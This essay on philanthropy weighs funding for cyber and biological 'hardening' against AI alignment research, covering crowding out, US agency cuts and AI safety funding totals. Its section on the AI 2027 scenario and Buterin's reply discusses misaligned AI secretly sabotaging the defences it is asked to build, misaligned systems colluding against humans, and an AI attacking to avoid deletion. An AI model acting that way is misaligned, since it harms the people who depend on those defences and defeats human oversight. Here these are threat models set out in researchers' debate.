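A need that has no funder today can still be a poor choice for a gift. Suppose a foundation gives $20 million to help water utilities install software repairs. If a government agency responds by cutting its own spending on that work by $12 million, the gift adds only $8 million. If the gift instead leads a legislature to add $30 million, funding for the work rises by $50 million. (In the notation used earlier, c is 0.6 in the first case and −1.5 in the second.) The gift's value also depends on when the government would have acted on its own, since a gift that only makes the work happen sooner can still prevent harm in the meantime.

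### How other funders respond to a gift

Economists have studied crowding out for decades, but they have mostly looked at how private donors respond when a charity gets a government grant. A donor to hardening instead needs to know how governments respond to private gifts.

Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, examined in unusual detail whether government grants reduce private donations to charities. They used tax returns from 1985 to 2002 for 8,062 American charities, all in social services such as housing, food and job training. A hurricane can bring a charity more donations and more public money at once, which would make it look as though the grants had attracted the donations. To avoid this, they used statistical instruments to isolate changes in grants that are unrelated to how much people want to help a particular charity.

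Each extra $1,000 of government grants to a charity reduced private giving by $727. In the preferred estimate, none of this fall came from donors who felt that their taxes had already paid. Charities cut their fundraising by $137, which lost them $772 in gifts, while donors responded to the grant itself by giving $45 more. Counting the money saved on fundraising, a charity ended up with $410 more to spend. However, the estimate changed a lot depending on whether the sample included charities that had reported fundraising costs in only one year.

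Other studies disagree about the size of the effect and even its direction. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) summarises several that Andreoni or his co-author Abigail Payne worked on. *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (Heutel, 2012) also used American tax returns but reached the opposite conclusion.

| Charities studied | Effect of a government grant on private giving | Source |
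|---|---|---|
| American nonprofits (Payne's 1998 study) | Falls by about 50% of the grant | Andreoni |
| 8,062 American social service charities | Falls by 73% of the grant | Andreoni and Payne |
| More than 13,000 Canadian charities | Falls by close to 100% of the grant | Andreoni |
| More than 5,000 applications for British lottery grants | Other income seems to rise | Andreoni |
| A large panel of American nonprofits | Rises, especially for young charities | Heutel |

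The British study has the most convincing design. A panel of citizens scored each application, and the economists compared charities with similar scores, including cases where the lower scorer won the grant. The winners' total income rose and stayed higher after the year of the award. The evidence that grants drew in other money was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million. Bredtmann and Martínez Flores (2023), in *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, reviewed the wider literature and called the evidence mixed, with a number of studies finding only small effects. There is no good reason to treat the 73 per cent figure as a constant, but applying it to hardening would reduce the $20 million gift to $5.5 million.

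Heutel is one of the few economists to have tested whether private donations reduce government grants, which is the effect that matters here. He found no evidence that they do. That is encouraging, but his data came from tax returns, which show only the public money that reaches nonprofits. If an agency dismissed ten of its own engineers because a foundation had started paying for some, the returns wouldn't show it. His result also doesn't rule out an effect on grants.

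Donations might reduce public support for government spending. *Does charitable giving crowd out support for government spending?* (2018) reports survey experiments in which people randomly assigned to read about charitable giving in a particular area were less likely than others to support additional government spending, though the effect varied with the issue and with people's politics. Survey answers are weak evidence of how budgets would change, and few voters have opinions about substation controllers. The risk seems greater for work the public notices, such as a charity restoring a hospital's computers.

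Donations for hardening are probably most likely to displace other spending where an agency already has a budget for the same work, as health agencies do for disease surveillance. They are least likely to do so where no agency has accepted responsibility, as with plans for shutting down a rogue AI system. A donor can learn more by reading the relevant agency's budget and asking its officials what they would do without the gift than by using an average from the table.

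The American results suggest a cheap precaution. If charities lose money mainly because they stop asking for it, a donor can require them to keep asking. Andreoni and Payne calculate that charities required to maintain their fundraising would have kept all their donations and gained the extra $45. A foundation could similarly require a security nonprofit to keep applying for public contracts throughout the grant.

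A large gift can also attract other donations to a project that is useless until fully funded. Andreoni points out that if no single donor can cover the fixed costs, everyone may give nothing because they expect the project to fail. Fundraisers avoid this by collecting about 30 per cent of the target from a few large donors before they announce the campaign. If a production line for respirators costs $50 million, a foundation that commits the first $20 million might persuade others to provide the rest, so its gift could plausibly add $50 million in total. The same $20 million spread over existing training courses would probably attract much less other money.

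### Public budgets that shrank

The argument that governments leave little for donors to do holds only if governments keep paying. Since January 2025, the US government has cut its cybersecurity agency, some vaccine projects, and a service that shares warnings with towns and states.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads American civilian cyber defence. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* traces its staff losses. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, reports an early plan to replace some of the staff. Two articles in the trade publication MeriTalk, *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* and *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*, cover the situation in November 2026.

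| Date | CISA's staff |
|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | About 1,000 people left, nearly a third of the workforce |
| Budget proposal for fiscal 2026 | The White House sought to go from 3,732 positions to 2,649 |
| Early 2026 | The acting director planned to hire 300 people |
| Budget proposal for fiscal 2027 | The White House sought to remove about 867 positions and $385 million |
| June 2026 | The homeland security secretary said CISA probably needed about 600 more people, and that hiring them could take a year |
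| September 2026 | About 250 prospective hires were waiting for security clearance |
| 19 November 2026 | Senators heard that CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025 |
| 25 November 2026 | The White House said CISA had added more than 200 people, expected more than 400 others and had waived hiring limits |

Even if all 400 arrive and nobody else leaves, CISA will have several hundred fewer people than it started with. The administration has been hiring while proposing a budget with fewer positions, so it is hard to predict how large the agency will be in two years.

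Nobody has measured how much security the country lost. Senator Warner tried to find out in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*). In August, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to examine the effects. At the November hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin said that CISA had identified a threat to water systems in July and briefed the states, and that the proposed cuts would fall on the programmes that do this work. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to run CISA, replied that spending reduces risk only if it goes on the right things. That is generally true, but it is no reason to expect the remaining money to be better spent.

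The cuts do little to make cybersecurity as a whole look neglected. CISA's budget has been about $3 billion, so losing $385 million would cut it by about 13 per cent. Under the logarithmic rule, that would make the next dollar only about 15 per cent more valuable, which is tiny compared with the tenfold and hundredfold differences between causes. The case for donating is much stronger where a particular service has lost its public funding.

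That happened to the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which lost its federal funding in September 2025 and now charges membership fees. CISA had already cut about $10 million a year from the centre and its sister service for election offices that March, and the nonprofit that runs the centre spent more than $1 million a month of its own money to keep services going. A foundation could have replaced the $10 million, which was about half of what Hewlett's new programme for security and technology will spend each year and about a third of one per cent of CISA's budget.

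The vaccine cuts were larger. In August 2025 the US health department announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects, worth almost $500 million in total. It let some late-stage work finish but said BARDA would start no new mRNA projects. mRNA vaccines matter for engineered pandemics because developers can adapt them quickly once they know a pathogen's genetic sequence. The department had already cancelled about $766 million in awards to Moderna for a bird flu vaccine.

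Donors and companies filled only parts of these gaps. CEPI, the vaccine coalition, agreed in December 2025 to pay up to $54.3 million for a late-stage trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. That is 7 per cent of the value of the cancelled awards, which also covered other work. Governments provide much of CEPI's money, so this was only partly philanthropy. In a note on research, written for charity leaders, Desjacques (2026) concludes that private donations are unlikely to make up for public funding cuts and advises nonprofits to present their work as a complement to government.

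In cybersecurity, AI companies have done more than foundations. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argue that cuts at CISA and elsewhere left a gap, which Anthropic and OpenAI filled by taking on work that governments should lead. This seems only half right. Anthropic started Project Glasswing because its new model was dangerously good at finding software flaws, and it would probably have done so even if CISA had been at full strength. The companies also do different work from the government. Their models find flaws and write fixes, whereas the federal government has traditionally collected intelligence from public and private sources and advised infrastructure owners on how to respond. OpenAI's training pilot with MS-ISAC helps a little, but a company that sells AI models is badly placed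 to give neutral advice on AI's risks.

The cuts make crowding out less of a concern for donors, because a government that has already withdrawn its money can't withdraw it again in response to a gift. But that government is also less likely to take over a successful pilot. Rescuing a service might make the cut easier to defend, since officials can point to the service's survival as evidence that it never needed public money. A foundation that pays for a service like MS-ISAC should probably also pay someone independent to record what the towns that can't afford the fees have lost.

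### What a few years are worth

Suppose a government would build some defence in three years without any help, and a gift gets it built now. If the world faces a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe each year (an invented figure) and the defence removes a twentieth of that risk, the gift reduces the total risk by about

3 × 4% × 1/20 = 0.6 percentage points

The exact figure is nearer 0.55, because a world that has already suffered the catastrophe gains nothing from protection in later years.

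How much the government's plans matter to a donor depends on what the donation buys. Suppose the defence is a service that costs $20 million a year and removes 0.2 points of risk each year, and the donor stops paying when the government starts. The service costs the donor $100 million per point whether the government takes over after one year or three. A $30 million stockpile that removes the same amount of risk each year costs $50 million per point if the government would have bought it in three years, but $150 million per point if it would have done so in one. In either case, the government saves its own $30 million for something else. A donor therefore needs to think harder about the government's plans before buying a stockpile than before funding a service.

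Nobody knows in advance when the government will act. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it will act in one year, a 30 per cent chance that it will take three, and a 20 per cent chance that it will take ten, a gift that funds the work now brings it forward by 3.4 years on average. Two of those years come from the 20 per cent chance of long inaction. A donor who plans around the most likely outcome, one year, will undervalue the gift by more than two-thirds. CISA's recent history suggests that long inaction, or even retreat, is a real possibility.

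A gift can also delay government action. Suppose the donor pays for three years, and the agency, seeing that someone else is doing the job, starts two years later than it otherwise would have. The defence lapses for those two years, so the gift adds a net one year of defence and removes 0.2 points of risk instead of 0.6.

These calculations assume that every year is equally dangerous. Timing would matter much more in a rapid AI takeoff, which would be over before a government could order new equipment, so only defences already in place would help.

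Suppose a donor's project would be ready in two years and the government's in five. The gift makes a difference only if takeoff begins between those dates, because before then neither project will be ready and afterwards both will be. A donor who expects takeoff very soon should therefore prefer quick projects, such as emergency drills, to slow ones, such as replacing a utility's control equipment, even if the new equipment would eventually protect more people.

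In a slower takeoff, the government would have time to react to early attacks, which is good for the world but reduces what the gift adds. If a frightening incident led the government to finish its five-year project in three, the donor's head start would shrink from three years to one.

### The dispute over Buterin's reply to "AI 2027"

Even defences that are ready in time might fail against a superhuman opponent. The most detailed public argument about this concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, trusts AI systems that are secretly misaligned. A combined system, Consensus-1, covers much of the land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons that had spread unnoticed, and drones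 kill the survivors.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in an essay that July. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts the essay with comments from Kokotajlo and several other researchers. Buterin expects a longer timeline than the scenario's but doesn't dispute it in the essay. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are, even though it also has medicine curing cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

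He suggests that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold, enough to make even measles die out. The three factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them is valid only if each measure works as well in combination as alone. He also wants people to have AI models on their own devices that warn them about manipulation. If time is short, he thinks it may be enough for politicians, officials and key programmers to have them.

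In cybersecurity, Buterin expects defenders to win eventually, because developers will use AI to find the flaws in their software before they release it. But those flaws must also be repaired, and Project Glasswing has a backlog of unrepaired ones. Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, accepts in *The End-State Fallacy* that AI could one day audit every line of code, but warns against assuming that the next few years will be like that. Lahav thinks AI is currently improving attacks faster than defences. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* similarly predicts that attackers will have opportunities in the short term and defenders will have the advantage in the long term. If both are right, a gift that speeds up repairs would do the most good in the next few years, and holding it back until defenders have the advantage would waste it.

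The main objection to Buterin is that his defences might be built by the AI systems they are meant to stop. In a reply to Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, points out that all the best AI systems in the scenario are on the same side. If an air filter or a virus detector threatened their plans, they could fail to invent it, or produce one that didn't work. More AI companies might not help much, because they would train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

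Tom Davidson, another researcher, thinks people could catch some of this sabotage. OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for its 50 best ideas for defences and ask human experts for theirs. If the AI had left out a good idea that the experts found, that would be some evidence of misalignment. Kokotajlo doubts that this evidence would lead to action. He thinks the AI could work visibly on many defences and neglect only the ones that would stop it, and OpenBrain's staff would never agree that the omissions proved anything. He compares this to the public's inability to force today's AI companies to reform how they govern themselves. He concedes that the outcome would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defences.

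They also disagree about how far a friendly AI could lag behind a misaligned one without losing to it. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lead would let the misaligned system win, and that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. Davidson replies that factories, robots and weapons take years to build, so six months shouldn't be decisive. He adds that Buterin's argument, if correct, makes it much more valuable for even one company to solve alignment, since its AI could then build defences against the others. On this view, funding for hardening makes alignment research more valuable.

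If no AI system is aligned, having several rival systems may not protect people. Lukas Finnveden, also replying to Kokotajlo, expects misaligned systems to cooperate against humans and share the gains. Davidson answers that one of them might betray the rest in exchange for a reward. Humans could promise this reward more credibly because they have courts and contracts. Finnveden supports offering such deals but thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that people would offer enough, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

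The sabotage objection is strong against defences that an advanced AI would invent, such as Buterin's wearable device that prints and injects medicines as needed. It is much weaker against a respirator that engineers designed and tested before such an AI existed. This is a good reason for donors to fund simple physical defences now instead of waiting for AI to make better ones cheaply. Kokotajlo himself agrees that longer timelines leave more room to develop and deploy defensive technology.

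He also argues that surviving the first attack isn't enough. France might protect its power grid from superintelligent hackers and still lose to an army of robots built with the combined industry of America and China. No foundation can buy a defence against that. Buterin's answer is deterrence: an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could fail. Suppose it expects to achieve 70 per cent of its aims by waiting, all of them if an attack succeeds, and none if it fails. It will attack if it puts its chance of success at 90 per cent, but not if masks, detectors and separate networks lower that to 60 per cent. Deterrence wouldn't stop the "blitz" described earlier, in which the AI expects its developer to delete it, because waiting would then be worth almost nothing and even a 10 per cent chance of success would justify an attack.

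Defences can also provoke rivals. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, gives anti-missile systems as an example of defensive technology that can make conflict more likely. It argues against relying mainly on developing defensive technology faster, with a partial exception for some biological defences. A stockpile of masks is unlikely to alarm another country, while an AI system that can disable attackers' computers might.

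In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before the first cases appeared. He meant this as a reason for pessimism about defences keeping up. It also suggests that a donor who funds a defence early may be paying for something nobody else would have built in time.

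## Whether alignment research is still small and short of people

People who would rather fund alignment research than hardening usually describe alignment as a small field that lacks money and staff. However, donors are on course to give about three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025, and the largest donor says staff time is now its main constraint.

### What donors give

The fullest public count of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a website where donors can fund publicly proposed projects. The bulletin, last updated on 1 November, covers 13 funders, whose figures add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

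Both totals are rough. Some money appears in two rows because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving, for example, supports the training charity BlueDot Impact, which also makes grants. Manifund doesn't expect these overlaps to change the overall picture much. Several figures are also guesses. The $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is estimated from the $130 million of grants it was finalising in June. By November, the Foundation had not published a list of those grants.

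"AI safety" in the bulletin covers much more than alignment research. It includes policy work, training courses and studies of the welfare of AI systems. It also includes some hardening, since biological and cyber defence are two of the four areas in the OpenAI Foundation's programme. Without the Foundation, the 2026 total is about $1.6 billion.

More than half of the total comes from Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the narrower figures in the last two rows of this table. The first row covers only the grants that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made.

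| What Coefficient Giving paid for | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $40 million | Over $140 million | No separate figure |
| Technical AI safety, AI security, and recruiting and training people | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

It isn't always clear which of these a headline figure includes. Coefficient Giving's page on its catastrophic-risks team describes a 2026 budget of around $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together, while in the September figures, AI alone exceeds $1 billion.

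The technical grants, which are the closest to alignment research, were about a third of the $409 million that Manifund lists for Coefficient Giving in 2025. If the same share applied to the $1.6 billion, about $550 million would go to technical research in 2026. This is a guess, since the share may differ a lot between funders and from year to year.

Coefficient Giving's technical team says the good its grants did per dollar stayed about the same as their total grew from $40 million to $140 million. Under the logarithmic rule, if the team had been the field's only funder, that growth should instead have cut the value of the next dollar by a factor of 3.5.

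One explanation is a backlog of good proposals. Coefficient Giving admits in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it was slow to see that progress in AI had made technical safety work more valuable, and that it was catching up. Another explanation is that the team was judging its own grants before most of the results were in. The claim is fair evidence that the field could use $140 million, but little evidence about whether it could use $1 billion.

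An outside donor's dollar may be worth more than Coefficient Giving's. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving says it can typically recommend grants to other donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next dollar on AI safety. Good Ventures declines to fund some promising groups, including certain conservative AI policy groups. Other groups want to get only a minority of their income from one source. If such a group caps Good Ventures' share at half, each dollar from elsewhere lets it accept another from Good Ventures, so c is −1 in the crowding-out formula. These limits apply more to policy groups than to laboratories. Coefficient Giving also made its estimate in 2025, when it was trying to attract donors and before its own spending took off.

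The same essay calls AI safety underfunded because philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work, roughly $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023. If climate giving has stayed at that level, it is now only five to eight times Manifund's 2026 total.

### Governments and AI companies

Public money looks small by comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million, but the British government pays only part of it. Other backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and private philanthropies. In the United States, the federal research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which pays universities to study how AI models work internally and how to control them. Its latest awards are about $1.5 million each for a year of work. Even 20 of them would cost $30 million, less than 2 per cent of what Manifund expects donors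 to give.

The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, which is more than the Alignment Project's whole fund. Nvidia set the $250 million value itself, as the AI companies did with their security credits.

AI developers probably spend far more than governments, though there is no reliable public total. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's staff would have to spend more of their effort checking that AI systems are safe, but he did not commit a specific sum (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

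If, hypothetically, three developers each employed 200 alignment researchers at $1 million per researcher, including computing, they would spend $600 million a year. This is slightly more than the $550 million guessed above for donors, so counting it would roughly double the estimated size of the field. Some of the work would be ordinary product development, but the same is true of much security spending.

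### Money from Anthropic's shares

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and several of its charitable promises are in shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out how much each promise might be worth and how soon charities could receive it.

| Source | Approximate value | When charities might receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company | $74 billion | No timetable |
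| Shares pledged by employees, with the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares | $112 billion at the offer price | Mostly from late 2027, if the founders keep their word |

The founders' pledges are the least certain. Anthropic's share prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they have no legal force. The founders may also have to wait up to a year to sell their shares. Employees can mostly sell sooner, but some will put their shares in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a working charity.

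The values also move with the share price. Canelakes calculates that the company's fund and the employees' pledges, with their matching gifts, lost about $12 billion in value between Thursday and the following Monday. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* cites the worse case of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was one of effective altruism's main financial backers until his cryptocurrency fraud came to light. Charities close to the movement have since learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

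Nobody knows how much of this wealth will go to alignment. Charities working on poverty and animal welfare are preparing for it too. If 1 per cent of the founders' pledges went to AI safety each year, that would add about $1.1 billion, or 60 per cent, to Manifund's total for 2026.

A windfall of that size would make money even less scarce in alignment research, but the same donors might choose hardening instead, so it's unclear which field will need a gift more in 2028. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more than the same amount in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use a larger budget. On that reasoning, a donor who expects the windfall should now fund whatever would be slow to build once the money arrives, which in alignment is mainly experienced staff.

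### Many beginners, few supervisors

Plenty of people want to work in AI safety. The field's fellowships (short research training programmes) expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. If every fellowship matched that rate, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year. Most probably have a lower rate, because MATS is unusually prestigious.

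These recruits need supervision, and experienced researchers are much harder to find. Employers therefore prefer candidates who can already work alone. If a field had 300 senior researchers who could each supervise four juniors, it would have room for 1,200 juniors, which is fewer than one year's graduates. A donor who offered to pay the salaries of 500 more juniors would mostly get poorly supervised work, or would push up the pay of juniors whom employers already wanted.

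Organisations also struggle to find research managers and heads of operations. A good head of operations can make it possible to hire several researchers, so a vacancy in that role can delay a whole laboratory's work and leave its budget unspent.

Funding can produce senior people, but slowly. Coefficient Giving's first grant to the programme that became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was a summer project run by students. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and some of its early alumni are presumably experienced enough to supervise others. That growth took seven years, which would be too slow to help if a rapid takeoff is two years away.

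Hiring from outside the field is faster. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. If the mathematicians come and do useful work, the shortage will have been partly due to not recruiting outside the field. It is too early to know whether they will, and even a leading mathematician may need a year or more to learn which problems matter.

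Small projects still run short of money. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a fund within Manifund, received 581 applications for grants from a $1 million pool. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, but the money covered only 33 grants of about $30,000 each. If all 33 went to endorsed projects, funding the other 58 would have taken about $1.8 million more. That may be an excellent use of money, but a donor with $100 million could spend only a small part of it this way.

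### Too few people to choose the grants

Grantmakers investigate proposals, advise applicants and recommend which projects to fund. In March 2026 a former member of Coefficient Giving's staff estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide did this for AI safety, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. He said he had low confidence in the estimate, which took him 20 minutes. It now looks low, since by November Manifund counted 43 grant staff on AI-focused teams at Coefficient Giving alone. If 60 people handled the whole $1.85 billion, each would handle about $31 million a year.

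*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post by a manager at Coefficient Giving, says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. It argues that if the organisation hires one person fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year. Much of the work goes into creating new projects. A grantmaker finds a gap, searches for someone to found an organisation that could fill it, and helps that person get started. This takes much longer per dollar than answering applications.

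Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected in the comments that he could name five established groups that could each use another $10 million. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people part-time for a month or two and gives away millions on their advice. He asked why, if that works, Coefficient Giving is so short of grantmakers.

The reply gave several reasons why a good group might still have a funding gap. Some groups want other donors. Some could use more money well, but not well enough for Coefficient Giving to choose them over its alternatives. Others have only recently become able to grow, or are waiting for a review. Only the last two reasons come from a lack of staff.

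Later events mostly support Alexander. With twelve part-time advisers, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in grants in its 2026 round, more than twice the upper end of its forecast. Lightcone Commons, a newer fund that works in a similar way, planned to give $15 million to $25 million in its first round and now expects to give about $45 million. Coefficient Giving has sped up too. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator, and in August 2026 it committed $352 million across technical safety, security and training, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

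The speed caused problems. The head of the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process said the round had caused confusion and delays, and that some recommended grants had not gone ahead. The shortage of grantmakers seems to limit how carefully donors choose and how many new organisations they can start more than how much they can give. For someone with a large sum to give, careless choices may be the bigger worry, since the recipient of a bad $50 million grant can hire people away from a better project.

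### Whether AI could do the research

Many employees of leading AI companies expect AI to automate all of AI research and development within a year or two, according to the recruitment post. That could ease the shortage of alignment researchers, depending on which part of the work AI takes over.

Suppose an alignment project needs 400 hours of coding and experiments from a junior researcher, and 100 hours from a senior one who chooses the question and checks the answer. A senior researcher who works 1,600 hours a year can oversee 16 projects, which is enough full-time work for four juniors. If AI does all the junior work, the senior researcher can still oversee only 16 projects. The field gains little, because it already has more juniors than it can supervise.

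If AI instead cut the senior researcher's 100 hours to 25, the number of projects would quadruple. But that would mean trusting an AI system to judge whether research on controlling AI is sound. A misaligned system could approve work that wouldn't constrain it, much as Demski fears it might sabotage people's defences. Checking is easier when the result is a mathematical proof or a number from an experiment that others can repeat, and much harder when researchers disagree about what the experiment shows.

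Automation raises the amount of money the field can use, because a donor can buy computing far more easily than they can find experienced researchers. Coefficient Giving already encourages its strongest grantees to plan for larger computing budgets. If AI agents become good at running experiments, a grant for computing could produce useful results within a year, while a grant to train supervisors would take several years. Supervisors are scarce, and they would then matter even more because each would have more results to check.

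### Whether hardening can hire more easily

A shortage of people makes an extra dollar worth less if part of it goes on higher pay for the same workers. Call h the share of a dollar that turns into additional work. With crowding out included, a donated dollar is then worth

h(1 − c)k/x

If h were 0.4 in alignment and 0.8 in hardening, the shortage would double the value of a dollar in hardening relative to one in alignment. These values are invented. A donor who has already allowed for the shortage when estimating k shouldn't adjust for it again. Higher pay can also do some good, since it can persuade a good researcher to leave a less useful job.

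h may well be higher in hardening. The world has about five million cybersecurity professionals. Securing a water utility is ordinary work for them, and they can do it well without believing that AI might take over. Likewise, a factory that moulds silicone can make respirators without employing a pandemic expert. Alignment research has no comparable pool of workers, although the mathematicians' institute is an attempt to find one.

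The advantage is smaller than it looks. Most of those professionals have employers who need them, and banks can pay more than hospitals. An open-source project needs people who know its code. AI companies also compete for the same security specialists. On one AI safety job board, nearly half of these companies' vacancies asked for information-security skills. Plans for catastrophic pandemics or rogue AI depend on very few people, perhaps as few as alignment does. So h is probably high for equipment and routine engineering, but no higher for specialised planning than it is for alignment.

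Hardening also relies on some of the same grantmakers. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work across AI safety and biosecurity. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named only three people on its resilience team. If those three distribute $250 million in 2026, each will handle about $83 million, compared with about $31 million per person if 60 people handle all AI safety grants.

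Employers in the two fields even recruit from each other. Michael Belinsky led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that supports academic research, until he left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor or announced winners for two AI safety competitions that it was due to decide in the summer. The delay may have other causes, but such delays are likely when a few experienced people run most of the programmes.

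A donor can get around this limit by making larger grants. Coefficient Giving's AI grants averaged about $1.8 million in 2025, by Manifund's figures. If each took an investigator two months, giving away $300 million this way would take about 28 years of staff time. Ordering 30 million respirators at $10 each would cost the same and might need only one investigation, though a much longer one. But two grants the size of Resolution's would also use up the $300 million. Large grants therefore save grantmakers' time in alignment too, and hardening has the advantage only where donors can buy something standard in bulk.

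### Recalculating the ratio

In 2025, organisations worldwide spent about 376 times as much on information security as the AI safety funders in the bulletin gave. The ratio fell to about 134 in 2026, because AI safety giving more than tripled while security spending grew by 16 per cent. Using the 2025 figures to argue that alignment is more neglected than security therefore overstates the ratio almost threefold.

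The comparison depends much more on what a donor counts as hardening than on the year. The table below divides several measures of 2026 hardening spending by the $1.6 billion of AI safety giving that excludes the OpenAI Foundation, and separately by the guess of $550 million for technical research. A ratio of 15 means that, if k and everything else were equal in both fields, the next dollar would do 15 times as much good in alignment as in hardening. A ratio below 1 favours hardening.

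| What counts as spending on hardening | Amount | Ratio to AI safety giving | Ratio to technical research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All information security | $247.5 billion | 155 | 450 |
| A tenth of it | $24.8 billion | 15 | 45 |
| A hundredth of it | $2.5 billion | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Targeted gifts and credits, at face value | $1.5 billion | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| The same, with credits at a tenth of face value | $0.5 billion | 0.3 | 1 |
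| Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants only | $0.15 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The targeted spending consists of OpenAI's Daybreak offer, Anthropic's commitments under Project Glasswing, the AI companies' $12.5 million for open-source security, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants and the estimate for the OpenAI Foundation. The total omits government programmes and counts the whole Daybreak offer in 2026, although defenders may use much of it in 2027.

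The highest ratio in the table is several thousand times the lowest, so the factor of two from the shortage of people and most of the errors in Manifund's estimates hardly matter.

The top row overstates spending on hardening relative to alignment because it counts every company's security budget but none of what AI developers spend on making their models follow instructions. If developers spent $10 billion a year on that, the ratio would fall from 155 to about 21. The bottom row understates the ratio because it compares one funder's biosecurity grants with the gifts of a dozen AI safety funders.

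Comparing two programmes at the same funder avoids both problems. In 2024 Coefficient Giving gave $40 million for technical AI safety and $30 million for biosecurity. In 2025 it gave more than $140 million and $65 million. Alignment research received a third more than biosecurity in the first year and more than twice as much in the second, so a donor can't assume that alignment is the more neglected of the two at a funder that knows both fields well.

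Counting government money can reverse that answer. BARDA, the US countermeasures agency, has $1.8 billion for 2026. Adding it to Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants would raise the last row's ratios from 0.1 to 1.2 and from 0.3 to 3.5. How much of it to add depends on what the donor plans to fund. A donor funding a new vaccine should count most of BARDA's budget, while one funding respirators for a pandemic that has no vaccine yet should count very little of it.
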